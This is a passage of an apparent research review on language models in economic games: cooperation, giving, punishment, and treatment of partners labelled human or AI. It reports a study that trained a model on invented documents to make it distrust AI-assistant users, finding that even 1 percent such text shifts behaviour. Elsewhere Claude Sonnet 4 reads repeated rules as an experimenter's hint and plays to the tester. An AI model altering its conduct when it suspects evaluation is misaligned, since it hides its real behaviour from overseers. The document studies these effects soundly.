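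Models with similar average cooperation rates can also differ in the last round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated 69.0 and 70.9 percent of the time overall, but 32.2 and 58.9 percent in the last round. Several other models cooperated regularly in earlier rounds but almost never in the last. GPT-4.1, for example, cooperated in 47 percent of ninth rounds and 1.5 percent of tenth rounds, and Gemini 3 Pro behaved similarly. Affonso interprets the newest Claude models' continued cooperation as a sign that they value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not have reasoned about the game ending.

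Other experiments make that second explanation plausible. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026), five models from 2024 and 2025 played prisoner's dilemmas that they knew would last exactly ten rounds. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game. The other four, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, cooperated in every round of every game. It seems more likely that at least some of these four didn't adjust to the end of the game than that all four value cooperation for its own sake.

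*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found something similar in the older Qwen 2.5 models. In a ten-round public goods game, people's contributions usually decline, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose, and they didn't fall even in an explicitly announced last round. The models contributed more when the prompt gave the game no fixed end, but they didn't respond to how many rounds were left.

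A fixed habit can also look like concern for the group. In the game used in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), group members contribute toward a target and risk losing their savings if the group misses it. Most models gave roughly their fair share at every level of risk, including zero, where contributions protected nobody. Several could say which choice was better at each level but still gave the same amount. A prompt that states a group target and the number of rounds suggests an equal split, so the models may simply have divided the target equally. A habit of contributing one's fair share would raise scores in several games and make them correlate, as in Thomson's account of shared elements, even if the models had no concern for the other players.

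A model's tendency to reciprocate may not carry over between experiments either. Affonso classifies LLaMA 3.3 70B as an "anti-reciprocator" because it cooperated less often after its opponent cooperated (14.3 percent of rounds) than after its opponent defected (22.2 percent). Pal and colleagues tested the same model by describing each possible outcome of the previous round and asking for its next move, 50 times per outcome. Averaged over the model's own previous move, its cooperation rate was 99 percent after the opponent cooperated and 41 percent after the opponent defected.

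These profiles are opposites, possibly because Affonso pooled ten games. If a model rarely cooperates in games where its opponents usually do, the pooled figures can look anti-reciprocal even if it reciprocates within each game. The prompts also differed. Pal and colleagues called the partner "another agent" and always described the cooperative option first. A preference for the first option could have inflated their figures, but it wouldn't explain the 58-point gap between those figures.

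When Pal and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt telling the models to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five switched to defecting nearly all the time. We would expect this from obedient models, but it means a strategy measured under a neutral prompt may not persist when a company tells its negotiating agent to get the best possible price.

### Giving, cooperating and punishing

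*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) reports results for each game separately, so we can calculate the correlations missing from Affonso's study. Li and Shirado tested four models and a reasoning version of each, with 100 trials per game. Every game lasted one round, so the models had no reason to build a reputation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to the partner, who would receive double. In the public goods game, players made the same choice in a group of four.

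| Model | Share given as dictator | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
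| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

Across these eight models, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game correlates at 0.99. These two games should agree most closely, and their prompts were also nearly identical, with the cooperative choice listed as Option A in both. Giving in the dictator game correlates at only 0.35 with the prisoner's dilemma and 0.46 with the public goods game. These figures are imprecise because they come from only eight models in four families. Even if the models were independent, the 95 percent interval around 0.35 would run from about −0.5 to 0.9.

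DeepSeek-V3 gave away nearly half of its points in the dictator game but cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. A model that cared about its partner's points should give more readily in the prisoner's dilemma, where the partner receives two points for each point it gives up. A preference for equal shares fits these results better. The dictator starts with 100 points and the recipient with none, so giving half makes them equal. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players start with 100 points and stay equal if both keep them.

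Punishment seems to be separate from cooperation, as it is in people. GPT-4o cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3, but it paid to punish a partner who hadn't returned its generosity in only 13 of 100 trials, while DeepSeek-V3 did so in 90. When someone else was the victim, GPT-4o punished in 98 trials and DeepSeek-V3 in 95. A score that added up all these choices wouldn't describe either model well.

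Li and Shirado's main finding was that reasoning reduced cooperation. The reasoning version of each model gave less as dictator and cooperated less in both dilemmas, though Claude's two versions differed by only 4 and 6 points in the dilemmas. Asking GPT-4o to reason in 15 steps reduced its contributions to the public good from 96 to 33 percent. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial they included ensuring its own self-interest. OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models punished less than their non-reasoning versions in all three punishment games, but DeepSeek's and Claude's punished less in one and more in the other two.

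Later results don't support a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish. Three of the pairs that Affonso tested differ mainly in whether the model reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 percent of the time without reasoning and 39.3 percent with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time without reasoning and 26.5 percent with it. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model in the third pair, cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, at 36.6 percent compared with 31.0 percent. Most of those games were repeated, so reasoning about later rounds can favor cooperation. That could explain why the results differ from those of Li and Shirado, who used single rounds.

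Kumar and colleagues compared 41 open models, including versions with and without reasoning from families such as Qwen3. On a scale from 0 (the best choice for the group) to 1 (the selfish choice), reasoning shifted models toward selfishness by an estimated 0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.11. This makes a very large average effect unlikely in those games, but it doesn't overturn the 2025 finding about particular models.

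### How much depends on the game

Kumar and colleagues also found that cooperation can depend much more on the game than on the model. They used six games for two groups of five players. In the easiest game, each player chooses an effort level and the lowest choice determines the group's reward. Models came close to the best outcome for the group in 64 percent of cases in that game, compared with 2.4 percent in the public goods game and 0.5 percent in a game about sharing a common resource. The gap between the effort game and the baseline game was 0.52 on a 0-to-1 scale, while the standard deviation between model families was 0.08 on the same scale.

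A large effect of the game on cooperation doesn't rule out a general disposition. Arithmetic can be much harder than spelling, yet the same children may do best at both. However, the statistical model assigned each language model one level of cooperativeness across all games, so the analysis assumed a general tendency instead of testing for one. The effort game also rewards coordination. If everyone else chooses the highest effort, a selfish player does best by choosing it too, so high effort may involve no sacrifice.

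Models in the same family can also behave very differently. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026), ten open models played five games, including chicken, where each player either swerves or dares the other to swerve and risks a crash. The 8-billion-parameter version of Granite 4.1 dared in 96 percent of rounds, but the 3- and 30-billion-parameter versions never did. In a game where two firms choose how much to produce, most Granite and Mistral models limited production to raise joint profit, while the Llama and Qwen models competed aggressively.

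The same team calculated how many runs it takes to tell models apart. In single-round games, the number of differences they could detect levelled off at about 150 runs per pairing. By that standard, Affonso's single trials with frontier models are too few to rank those models within any one game, even if the models' averages over many games are fairly precise.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, all three commercial models cooperated more when the experimenters raised every penalty tenfold from the lowest level. The increase was large for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o but very small for Mistral Large. Raising the penalties this way leaves the best strategy the same, so if models respond to it this differently, their ranking by cooperation may depend on the size of the numbers in the prompt, even within one game.

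There is little evidence on whether models released since April 2026 that cooperate in one game also cooperate in others. Malenfant's experiments included some of these models but covered only variations on a single situation. Even within that situation, Fable 5 helped a programmed partner far more often than it helped a live model.

### Changing one model instead of comparing many

Intervening on a single model can rule out some other explanations for a correlation between games, because the model's size and developer stay the same. If one disposition drives behaviour in several games, changing it should change the model's choices in all of them. A change in only one game is less conclusive, because the intervention may have affected something specific to that game. Researchers also need a control, since any training can change a model in ways unrelated to its purpose.

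Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a pattern of internal activity that made a model cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma the more strongly they added it. In the stag hunt, adding the same pattern made the model more likely to choose the safe option over the cooperative one. In a game where players want to coordinate but prefer different options, moderate amounts of it had no clear effect. This pattern can't be a general tendency to cooperate. The models in the study are old, though, and another pattern might work across games. The stag hunt may also be a poor test, since it didn't fit the cooperation factor in people either.

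Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, ran a much broader experiment. They tried to increase each of 24 traits, such as cooperation, narcissism and risk-taking, and measured what happened to the other 23. They used four methods:

- a system prompt that tells the model to show the trait
- eight example answers in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 example answers
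- reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that an AI judge rates highly on the trait

The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, which had not been trained as an assistant, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Not every method was possible with every model. The judge, GPT-5.6-luna, scored written answers to at least 100 questions per trait. None of these scores come from games with payoffs, so "cooperation" here means that an answer sounds cooperative to the judge.

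A factor analysis of 19 of the traits produced three factors, which account for about half of the variance and look very similar in all three models. The analysis used 73 to 89 altered copies of each model, so each factor groups traits that tend to change together when researchers alter a model in different ways. Cooperation loaded 0.78 on a factor with honesty-humility (0.92) and following moral rules (0.75). Agreeableness and caring about the user were on a different factor, and the method makes the factors uncorrelated. Both factors contain traits that people would call prosocial, so the analysis doesn't support a single factor for being good to others.

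Fine-tuning for cooperation had some worrying side effects. Averaged over the three models, it raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations and punitiveness by 0.62, and it lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each. These are standard deviations of scores on individual questions, after a transformation that stretches differences near the ends of the scale. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the side effects from correlations between human traits and got the direction of these four wrong.

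However, fine-tuning in general had similar effects. Hunter and colleagues trained copies of each model on neutral answers that weren't meant to encourage any trait, and calculated the average side effect of training for all the other traits. The table compares both results for Qwen3.5-9B with the effect of cooperation training.

| Trait measured | Cooperation training, average of three models | Training for other traits, Qwen3.5-9B | Neutral training, Qwen3.5-9B |
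|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.84 | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.52 | −0.99 | −0.34 |

Most of the rise in harmful compliance might therefore have happened whichever trait the models were trained on. Care for the user fell less after cooperation training than after typical training of Qwen3.5-9B, so learning to cooperate may even have limited the decline somewhat. The comparison is rough because the first column averages three models and the others describe one. The general effect probably occurs because fine-tuning undoes some of a model's training as an assistant. The changes in Qwen3.5-9B were in the direction of the version without that training, with a correlation of 0.88 across traits.

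The side effects also depended on the method. The pattern of side effects from fine-tuning correlated at 0.58 with the pattern from system prompts and at 0.42 with the pattern from reinforcement learning. If each trait were part of one underlying disposition and all the methods changed that disposition, we would expect these correlations to be higher. Training for honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism left honesty-humility almost unchanged. A single factor behind both traits would not easily explain this difference unless narcissism training mostly changed something else, such as a boastful style.

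Some of the patterns may come from the judge. If it scores answers with a modest tone higher on both cooperation and honesty, training that makes a model sound more modest would raise both scores. The two traits would then load on the same factor even if the model's willingness to cooperate hadn't changed. Reinforcement learning increases this risk because the same judge provides the reward, so the model can learn to write answers that the judge scores highly. A general preference for pleasant answers is a poor explanation for the side effects of cooperation training, because it should have raised the scores for agreeableness and care along with cooperation. But the judge could still produce these side effects by confusing more specific traits. For example, if cooperative answers insisted that everyone follow the group's rules, the judge might rate them as punitive and less caring.

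Hunter and colleagues had a second AI judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, score 1,200 of the answers. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.92 overall and between 0.69 and 0.95 for individual traits. This rules out a quirk of one judge as the main source of the scores, but both judges could make the same errors, and people did only spot checks. The team also did each training run only once, so we can't tell how much the side effects would vary between runs. A study could avoid the need for a judge by training a model to cooperate in one game and then counting its cooperative choices in several others. Training another copy on neutral material would show which changes were due to learning to cooperate.

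## How models treat partners described as human or as AI

In most of the games described so far, the prompt called the partner "another player" or "another agent". In a label condition, the prompt calls the partner a person or an AI, and the rest of the game stays the same. Psychologists use similar labels in experiments with people. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), participants were told that artificial agents filled or controlled some of the positions in their group, although every player was human.

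In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) gave six models the ultimatum game. The model proposed how to divide $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 with a responder, who was either a person or an AI model. In half of the prompts the model divided its own money, and in the other half it advised a user who was making the offer. Araujo and Uhlig ran each of the 16 combinations of amount, responder and role 50 or 100 times in fresh conversations, and discarded replies that were incomplete or didn't add up.

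The table shows each model's average offer as a percentage of the total. The other two columns show how many percentage points the offer changed with the responder and with the model's role, holding the stakes constant.

| Model | Average offer | Responder is a person | Model advises a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1 | +27.2 | −12.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | −23.6 | −1.1 |
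| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | +6.8 | −10.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | +12.9 | −5.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | −1.8 | −71.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | +6.6 | +0.9 |

Four of the six models offered more to partners described as human than to those described as AI. Gemma offered humans much less, and the difference for the larger Llama was too small to distinguish from chance. The larger Llama's role affected its offers far more than its partner did. When dividing $10 with an AI, it gave away about 92 percent if the money was its own and about 20 percent if it was advising a user.

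The wording of the prompts complicates the comparison between human and AI partners. A model acting for itself faced either "a person" or "another artificial intelligence model", so the second label also identified the partner as the same kind of thing as the model. In the advice prompts, the human responder was described only as "someone else", and the model had to infer that this meant a person.

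Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment with five consumer products, including ChatGPT, Claude and two versions of Gemini. All five offered more to partners described as human than to those described as AI, by between 4 and 25 points. Their average offers fell between 30 and 47 percent, close to what people offer one another. A bias toward people may be more uniform in these products than in the six models that Araujo and Uhlig tested. But the products' ranking by size of offer could still depend on the label, because their averages differ by at most 17 points, while the label's effect varies by 21 points across products.

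### Whether the models keep their order

Araujo and Uhlig don't report whether the models that offered most to AI responders also offered most to people, but we can calculate this from their published regression coefficients. The table gives the predicted offers at $10, as percentages.

| Model | Own money, to an AI | Own money, to a person | Advising, to an AI | Advising, to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
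| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 37 | 57 | 17 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19 | 11 | 34 | −6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 18 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71 | 103 | 82 | 83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 102 | 80 | 10 | 25 |
| Mistral 7B | 61 | 76 | 70 | 71 |

Three of the regression's predictions are impossible because it fits straight lines to offers that can't go below 0 or above 100. When the models divide their own money, their offers appear to show rank-order consistency without mean-level consistency. The two columns correlate at 0.85, even though Llama 3.2's offer shifts by 32 points. The two Llamas swap places at the top, Gemma and GPT-5 mini swap places at the bottom, and the other two models keep their positions.

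The regression behind these predictions assumes that raising the stakes has the same effect whoever the partner is. Araujo and Uhlig also report a fuller regression without that assumption, which fits most of the models much better. Here are the correlations at $10 from both regressions.

| What changes | Simpler regression | Fuller regression |
|---|---|---|
| Responder, when the model divides its own money | 0.85 | 0.83 |
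| Responder, when the model advises | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Role, with a human responder | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Role, with an AI responder | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The correlations between labels are high in both regressions. The simpler regression also suggests that the models rank in the same order when their role changes, as long as the responder is human. This result disappears in the fuller regression, mainly because of the larger Llama, whose predicted offer to a person falls from 113 percent of its own money to 1 percent when it advises.

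Models' offers to partners described as human and as AI are also less correlated at higher stakes. For models dividing their own money, the fuller regression gives correlations of 0.83 at $10, 0.85 at $100, 0.58 at $1,000 and 0.04 at $10,000. The last figure again depends on the larger Llama, whose predicted offer at $10,000 is 107 percent to an AI and 32 percent to a person. Without that model, the correlation is 0.68.

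Even at $10, six models are too few to settle whether there is a general cooperative disposition. The 95 percent interval around the correlation of 0.85 would run from about 0.1 to 0.98 if the models were independent, and they probably aren't, since two are Llamas. The human and AI labels also appeared in the same template, which can make even unrelated dispositions correlate. In the earlier worked example, that correlation was 0.36.

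Most of the models were also small, and their ranking may partly reflect how well they understood the game. A proposer gains nothing by offering 90 percent if the responder would accept 50. A model that makes this mistake with both kinds of partner will rank high with both, even if it has no concern for either. The result gives some support to the idea that models keep their ranking whether the partner is described as human or as AI, but it covers only offers in one game, and offers reflect more than generosity.

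### Generosity or fear of rejection

A proposer that cares only about its own money may still offer more to a partner labeled human than to one labeled AI. Suppose it has $100 to divide, gets nothing if its offer is rejected, and expects a person to accept $20 half of the time and $40 in 95 percent of cases. Offering $20 earns it 0.5 × 80 = $40 on average, while offering $40 earns 0.95 × 60 = $57. If it expects an AI to accept anything, it should offer the AI $1 and keep $99. The label then changes its offer by $39.

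The reasons models gave for their offers fit this account. Araujo and Uhlig found that models often defended generous offers as a way to avoid rejection. Mistral once advised a user to keep $1 and offer an AI $9, so that the AI would probably accept and the user would still get something. The revised version of *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* concludes that the apparently altruistic offers reflect the risk of rejection.

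Fear of rejection would still be a strange reason for some of these offers. The larger Llama's stated minimum as a responder averaged about 10 percent, yet it offered other AI models nearly everything. Either it predicted that they would demand far more than it did, or its written explanation doesn't describe what produced the offer. Araujo and Uhlig warn against treating the written reasons as proof of how a model decided.

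A guessing game gives better evidence about models' expectations. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to average 30 should guess 20. If everyone expects everyone else to reason this way without limit, the only stable guess is 0. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models to play against humans, against other AI models and against "AI models like you", 50 times each.

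In 21 of the 28 models, typical guesses were lower against AI models than against humans. The median across these 21 was 20 against humans and 0 against AI models. Kim interprets this as self-awareness, but it requires only that the models predict AI systems will follow the textbook solution and people won't. Telling the models that their opponents were like them lowered the average guess by only about one more point.

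In the ultimatum game, a model that expects AI partners to accept any positive offer, as the textbook solution requires, has a selfish reason to offer them less. In repeated games, it may also reciprocate less with AI partners because it expects them to defect. It could therefore seem kinder to people even if it gave equal weight to the payoffs of human and AI partners.

### Taking away the power to refuse

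Thielmann and colleagues suggest comparing the dictator and ultimatum games to separate concern for the partner from strategy. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) makes this comparison in ten models. It adapts the instructions from an experiment in Indian villages, with stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and asks each model 150 times in each condition. It doesn't vary whether the partner is human or AI.

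A proposer who considers rejection should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, as in the dictator game, where they can't. Only five of the ten models generally offered more in the ultimatum game: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing as dictator, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee, though it often offered more.

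Polachek and colleagues take this as a failure to distinguish between the games. These models may instead feel more obliged toward someone powerless, as some people might. The instructions also asked for only a number, so models that don't reason before answering had no room to think about rejection. Whatever the cause, we can't interpret an ultimatum offer from one of these models as generosity plus an extra amount to avoid rejection.

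### Beliefs and choices in a trust game

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, changed a model's beliefs about people and observed how it then treated them. They trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on more than 12,000 invented documents each. One set portrayed people who use AI assistants as mostly trying to help others, and a matching set portrayed them as mostly trying to exploit others. These are the prosocial and antisocial copies in the table.

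Each copy then played the investor in a trust game, with $10 to send or keep. The prompt described the partner as a person, as a regular user of an AI assistant, or as an AI agent. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to predict how much the partner would return if it sent all $10.

When the models knew nothing about the partner's past, the prosocial copies expected larger returns than the antisocial copies did from all three kinds of partner. They also sent more to people and AI-assistant users, but the difference was smaller for AI agents. The researchers then showed the models records of ten earlier exchanges, either generous or exploitative. In some versions, a random device with the same record decided the return instead of the partner.

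| Who decides the return | Record | Prosocial copies send | Antisocial copies send |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Generous | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| An AI-assistant user | Generous | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| A random device | Generous | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| A person | Exploitative | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| A random device | Exploitative | $5.4 | $7.2 |

Any money the device doesn't return still goes to the other participant, so a model that sends money out of concern for that participant has the same reason to send it through the device as to send it to the person directly. The antisocial copies sent $7.2 through an exploitative device and almost nothing to an exploitative person. Indifference to the other participant's earnings can't explain that gap, which seems more likely to reflect distrust of people's intentions or an unwillingness to let a person take advantage.

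The second row is harder to explain by beliefs. Prosocial and antisocial copies both predicted that a generous AI-assistant user would return about $15 out of $30. A selfish model acting on that prediction would send all $10, for a gain of $5, but the antisocial copies sent $3.7 and the prosocial ones $8.6. Either the antisocial copies gave up money to keep such users from profiting, or their prediction had little influence on how much they sent. In the dictator game, where recipients can't return money, the prosocial copies also gave more to AI-assistant users on average, though the results for antisocial copies varied a lot between training runs.

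Kumar, Eilender and Anderson repeated the work with another open model, OLMo. It also sent more money to an unfamiliar person after prosocial training than after antisocial training ($3.4 compared with $1.1). However, its expected returns were almost the same, at $12.6 after prosocial training and $13.2 after antisocial training. The antisocial copies didn't repeat the unusual earlier result of sending more money to the exploitative device than the prosocial copies did.

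The first two rows both describe a human, since an AI-assistant user is a person. The prosocial copies treated the two the same, but the antisocial copies sent the user half as much as the person. A model that cooperates with "a person" may therefore cooperate less with "a user". Beliefs about users shifted even when antisocial documents made up only 1 percent of the training material, so this difference can also come from text that looks ordinary. A new model version might treat people differently because of claims about them in its training data.

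### Favouring one's own kind

Models could also treat a partner differently because the label places it in their own group or outside it. Social psychologists have long known that people favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, looked for this bias in six small open models. Each simulation had 20 agents, half called Kappa and half Tilon. At each turn an agent met a randomly chosen partner and could, for example, compliment, cooperate with or criticise it. Each action changed a trust score by between −0.15 and +0.20.

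Agents treated both groups alike when the prompts hid the groups. With the groups shown, the average change in trust was higher within a group than between groups in all six models, with differences ranging from 0.011 for OLMo to 0.054 for Qwen3. The names carried no information about how anyone would behave, but the agents saw their current trust scores, so small early differences could influence later choices.

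Limited evidence suggests that models do not favour AI partners over partners clearly described as human, as they might if they saw AI systems as their own group. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that agents dividing points favoured their own group over another group of agents, but not when the prompt described the other group as human.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a study of conformity, gives a more mixed picture. Models didn't discount the opinion of a human majority, but they showed their strongest favouritism toward a majority of AI systems. The paper also notes that developers publish a lot about how models should treat users and much less about how they should treat other AI agents. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the favouritism comes from training or persists despite it.

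In *Comparing LLM and Human Responses to Human- and AI-labeled Partners*, the old model GPT-3.5 had 2,000 conversations with copies of itself that were labelled either human or AI. It asked more questions and was more polite when its partner was labelled human, but wrote more words and expressed more positive feeling when its partner was labelled AI. Whether it appears to favour humans or AIs therefore depends on which of these behaviours researchers measure.

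### Imitating experiments on people

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about economic games, so a label effect might reproduce published results. A model that imitated how humans treat each other would offer people 40 or 50 percent. Of the six models in the first experiment, only DeepSeek-R1 comes close when dividing its own $10 with a person. Gemma and GPT-5 mini offer far less, and the other three offer far more. Araujo and Uhlig also found little sign of copying in the models' written reasons. Imitation fits the products in Gu's study better, because their offers are in the human range.

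A model could instead imitate how people treat machines. If so, whether its partner is called a human or an AI should matter little in strategic games and more in the dictator game, as in the meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues. Ozkes and Hanaki (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents the same, although they gave up more money when a human benefited from the algorithm's earnings. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that calling one member of a group an AI changed people's contributions by less than 5 percent of what they had.

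DeepSeek-R1 shifted by 27 points and Gemma by 24 in the other direction. Both shifts are much larger than any of these, so simple imitation of human label effects explains them poorly. The GPT-3.5 conversations also differed from a companion study of people. Use of the word "like" was the only language measure that changed in a similar way in both.

Asking models to imitate humans doesn't reliably make them do so either. When Polachek and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to decide as a human would, offers rose in seven of the ten models. Most of those seven had already been offering more than the villagers in the original experiment, so the instruction moved them further from the human results. The models seem to associate "human" with generosity, but not with how much people actually offered.

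### Guessing what the tester wants

People in experiments sometimes work out what the researcher hopes to find and behave accordingly. Models may do the same, since an otherwise bare prompt that mentions whether the partner is a human or an AI suggests that the difference should matter.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, saw signs of this in a two-player public goods game. Each player received 10 points per round for 20 rounds, and each point put in the pot returned 0.8 points to each player. The prompt said that the partner was either "another AI agent" or the model itself, by name. The second description was false, because GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick against Qwen3. The prompt also told each model to value collective welfare or its own payoff, or gave it no goal.

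Long and Teplica then repeated the experiment with a reworded prompt, without restating the rules and the partner's name in every round or asking the models for their reasons. The table shows how many more points per round each model contributed when told it was playing against itself.

| Model | Both told to value collective welfare, first version | Same, second version | Both told to value own payoff, first version | Same, second version |
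|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In the first version, describing the partner as a copy made selfish models more generous and public-spirited models less generous. In the second version, nearly all of these effects were smaller, and some reversed. When models were given no goal, the effect was about half a point or less in both versions.

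Claude Sonnet 4's written reasoning suggests that the repeated rules were one cause. In a small number of rounds, it treated them as a hint from the experimenter, "which suggests they want me to reconsider my strategy". In one game it counted seven reminders. These remarks appeared only when the prompt named the model as its own partner. If the reminders changed how models played, part of the large effect in the first version was a reaction to the experimenter rather than the partner.

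*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* gives stronger evidence that merely mentioning a trait can affect cooperation. Nine models played a single prisoner's dilemma after reading how similar their partner was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. Six of them always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, and GPT-4o chose roughly at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent similarity, in 7 of 10 trials, and never at 100 percent.

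This kind of cooperation does not require concern for the partner. Many of the models assumed that a partner with similarity *s* would make the same choice as they did with probability *s* and would otherwise defect. With Affonso's payoffs, cooperating then earns 3*s* on average and defecting always earns 1, so cooperating earns more whenever *s* is above one third. The models reasoned mostly about their own payoffs and rarely showed concern for total welfare. A model that cooperates more with AI partners because it expects them to reason as it does may have no similar reason to cooperate with a person.

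However, part of the effect didn't depend on what the score meant. Three models cooperated more even when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde reports that it made little difference whether a score came from a meaningful comparison or from random numbers. The models may have treated any mention of similarity as a suggestion to cooperate, and they could treat a label such as "human" the same way.

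Telling a model how long it will keep its partner raises the same problem. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Phi cooperated in 28 percent of rounds with a fixed partner and 50 percent with changing ones, whereas people cooperate more with fixed partners. Gemma cooperated slightly less with changing partners (88 percent) than with a fixed one (93 percent). But the changing partners also had no memory, and the model had no history with them to refer to. The fixed-partner prompt also described the model itself as "a human decision-maker" with limited ability to calculate. Any of these details could explain the results, so they are weak evidence about whether the models understood the value of a lasting partner.

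### A design that separates the explanations

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by having the same models play both the dictator game and the ultimatum game with each partner label, since the explanations predict different results in this design.

| Why a model might offer people more | Dictator game | Ultimatum game | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cares more about people | Gives people more | Offers people more | The gap remains when the prompt states how likely each offer is to succeed |
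| It expects people to refuse low offers | No gap | Offers people more | The gap disappears when the prompt states those chances |
| It imitates how people treat machines | Gives people clearly more | Small gap | The gap disappears in an invented game with the same incentives |
| It guesses what the tester wants | Could go either way | Could go either way | Irrelevant facts about the partner also change its offers |

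In an invented example, a model playing the dictator game gives a person 30 percent and an AI 20 percent. In the ultimatum game, it offers the person 45 percent and the AI 25 percent. The gap between the two partners is 10 percentage points in the first game and 20 in the second. The simplest reading is that 10 points come from greater concern for the person, and the other 10 from different expectations about whether each partner would reject a low offer.

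This subtraction assumes that the two motives add together, which may not be true. A model that would give a person half anyway has no reason to offer more to avoid rejection, even if it thinks people reject low offers. The subtraction also makes no sense for models that give more as dictators than as proposers, as half the models in the study by Polachek and colleagues did. Researchers should therefore ask each model what it expects the partner to do, as Kumar, Eilender and Anderson did, and check that a stated chance of rejection changes its offers.

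Researchers should also measure how differently a model treats partners under two descriptions of a human, such as "a person" and "a regular user of an AI assistant". If that difference is as large as the one between partners described as human and as AI, the effect has more to do with wording than with whether the partner is described as human or AI.

The single-round prisoner's dilemma is a poor choice for this purpose because, as Tewolde finds, recent models nearly always defect in it, with or without reasoning. If every model's cooperation rate is close to zero, the game can't show whether describing the partner as human or as AI changes how the models rank. Gifts in the dictator game vary more between models and don't depend on predicting the partner, so they would better test whether the models most generous to AI partners are also the most generous to people. The amounts that trustees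 return in a single-round trust game would provide a second measure with the same advantage.

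## Whether scores earned with AI partners predict behaviour toward real people

Changing a partner's label changes only what the prompt says about that partner. Real people also make their own moves, and most models respond to those moves, so a cooperation rate depends on both the model and its partner.

### Splitting a score between two parties

Psychologists have this problem when they study how people treat one another. If Ann is friendly to Ben, it could be because Ann is friendly to everyone, because everyone is friendly to Ben, or because the two of them get on. The American psychologist David Kenny developed the social relations model to separate these possibilities. Applied to language models, it is

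cooperation rate = overall mean + model effect + partner effect + pairing effect.

The model effect is how much more a model cooperates than other models do, averaged over partners. The partner effect is how much more cooperation a partner gets than other partners do, averaged over models. The pairing effect is the part of a model's cooperation with a particular partner that the overall average and the other two effects don't explain. Here are invented cooperation rates, in percent, for three models that each meet the same three partners.

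| Model | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partner 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Average | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 |

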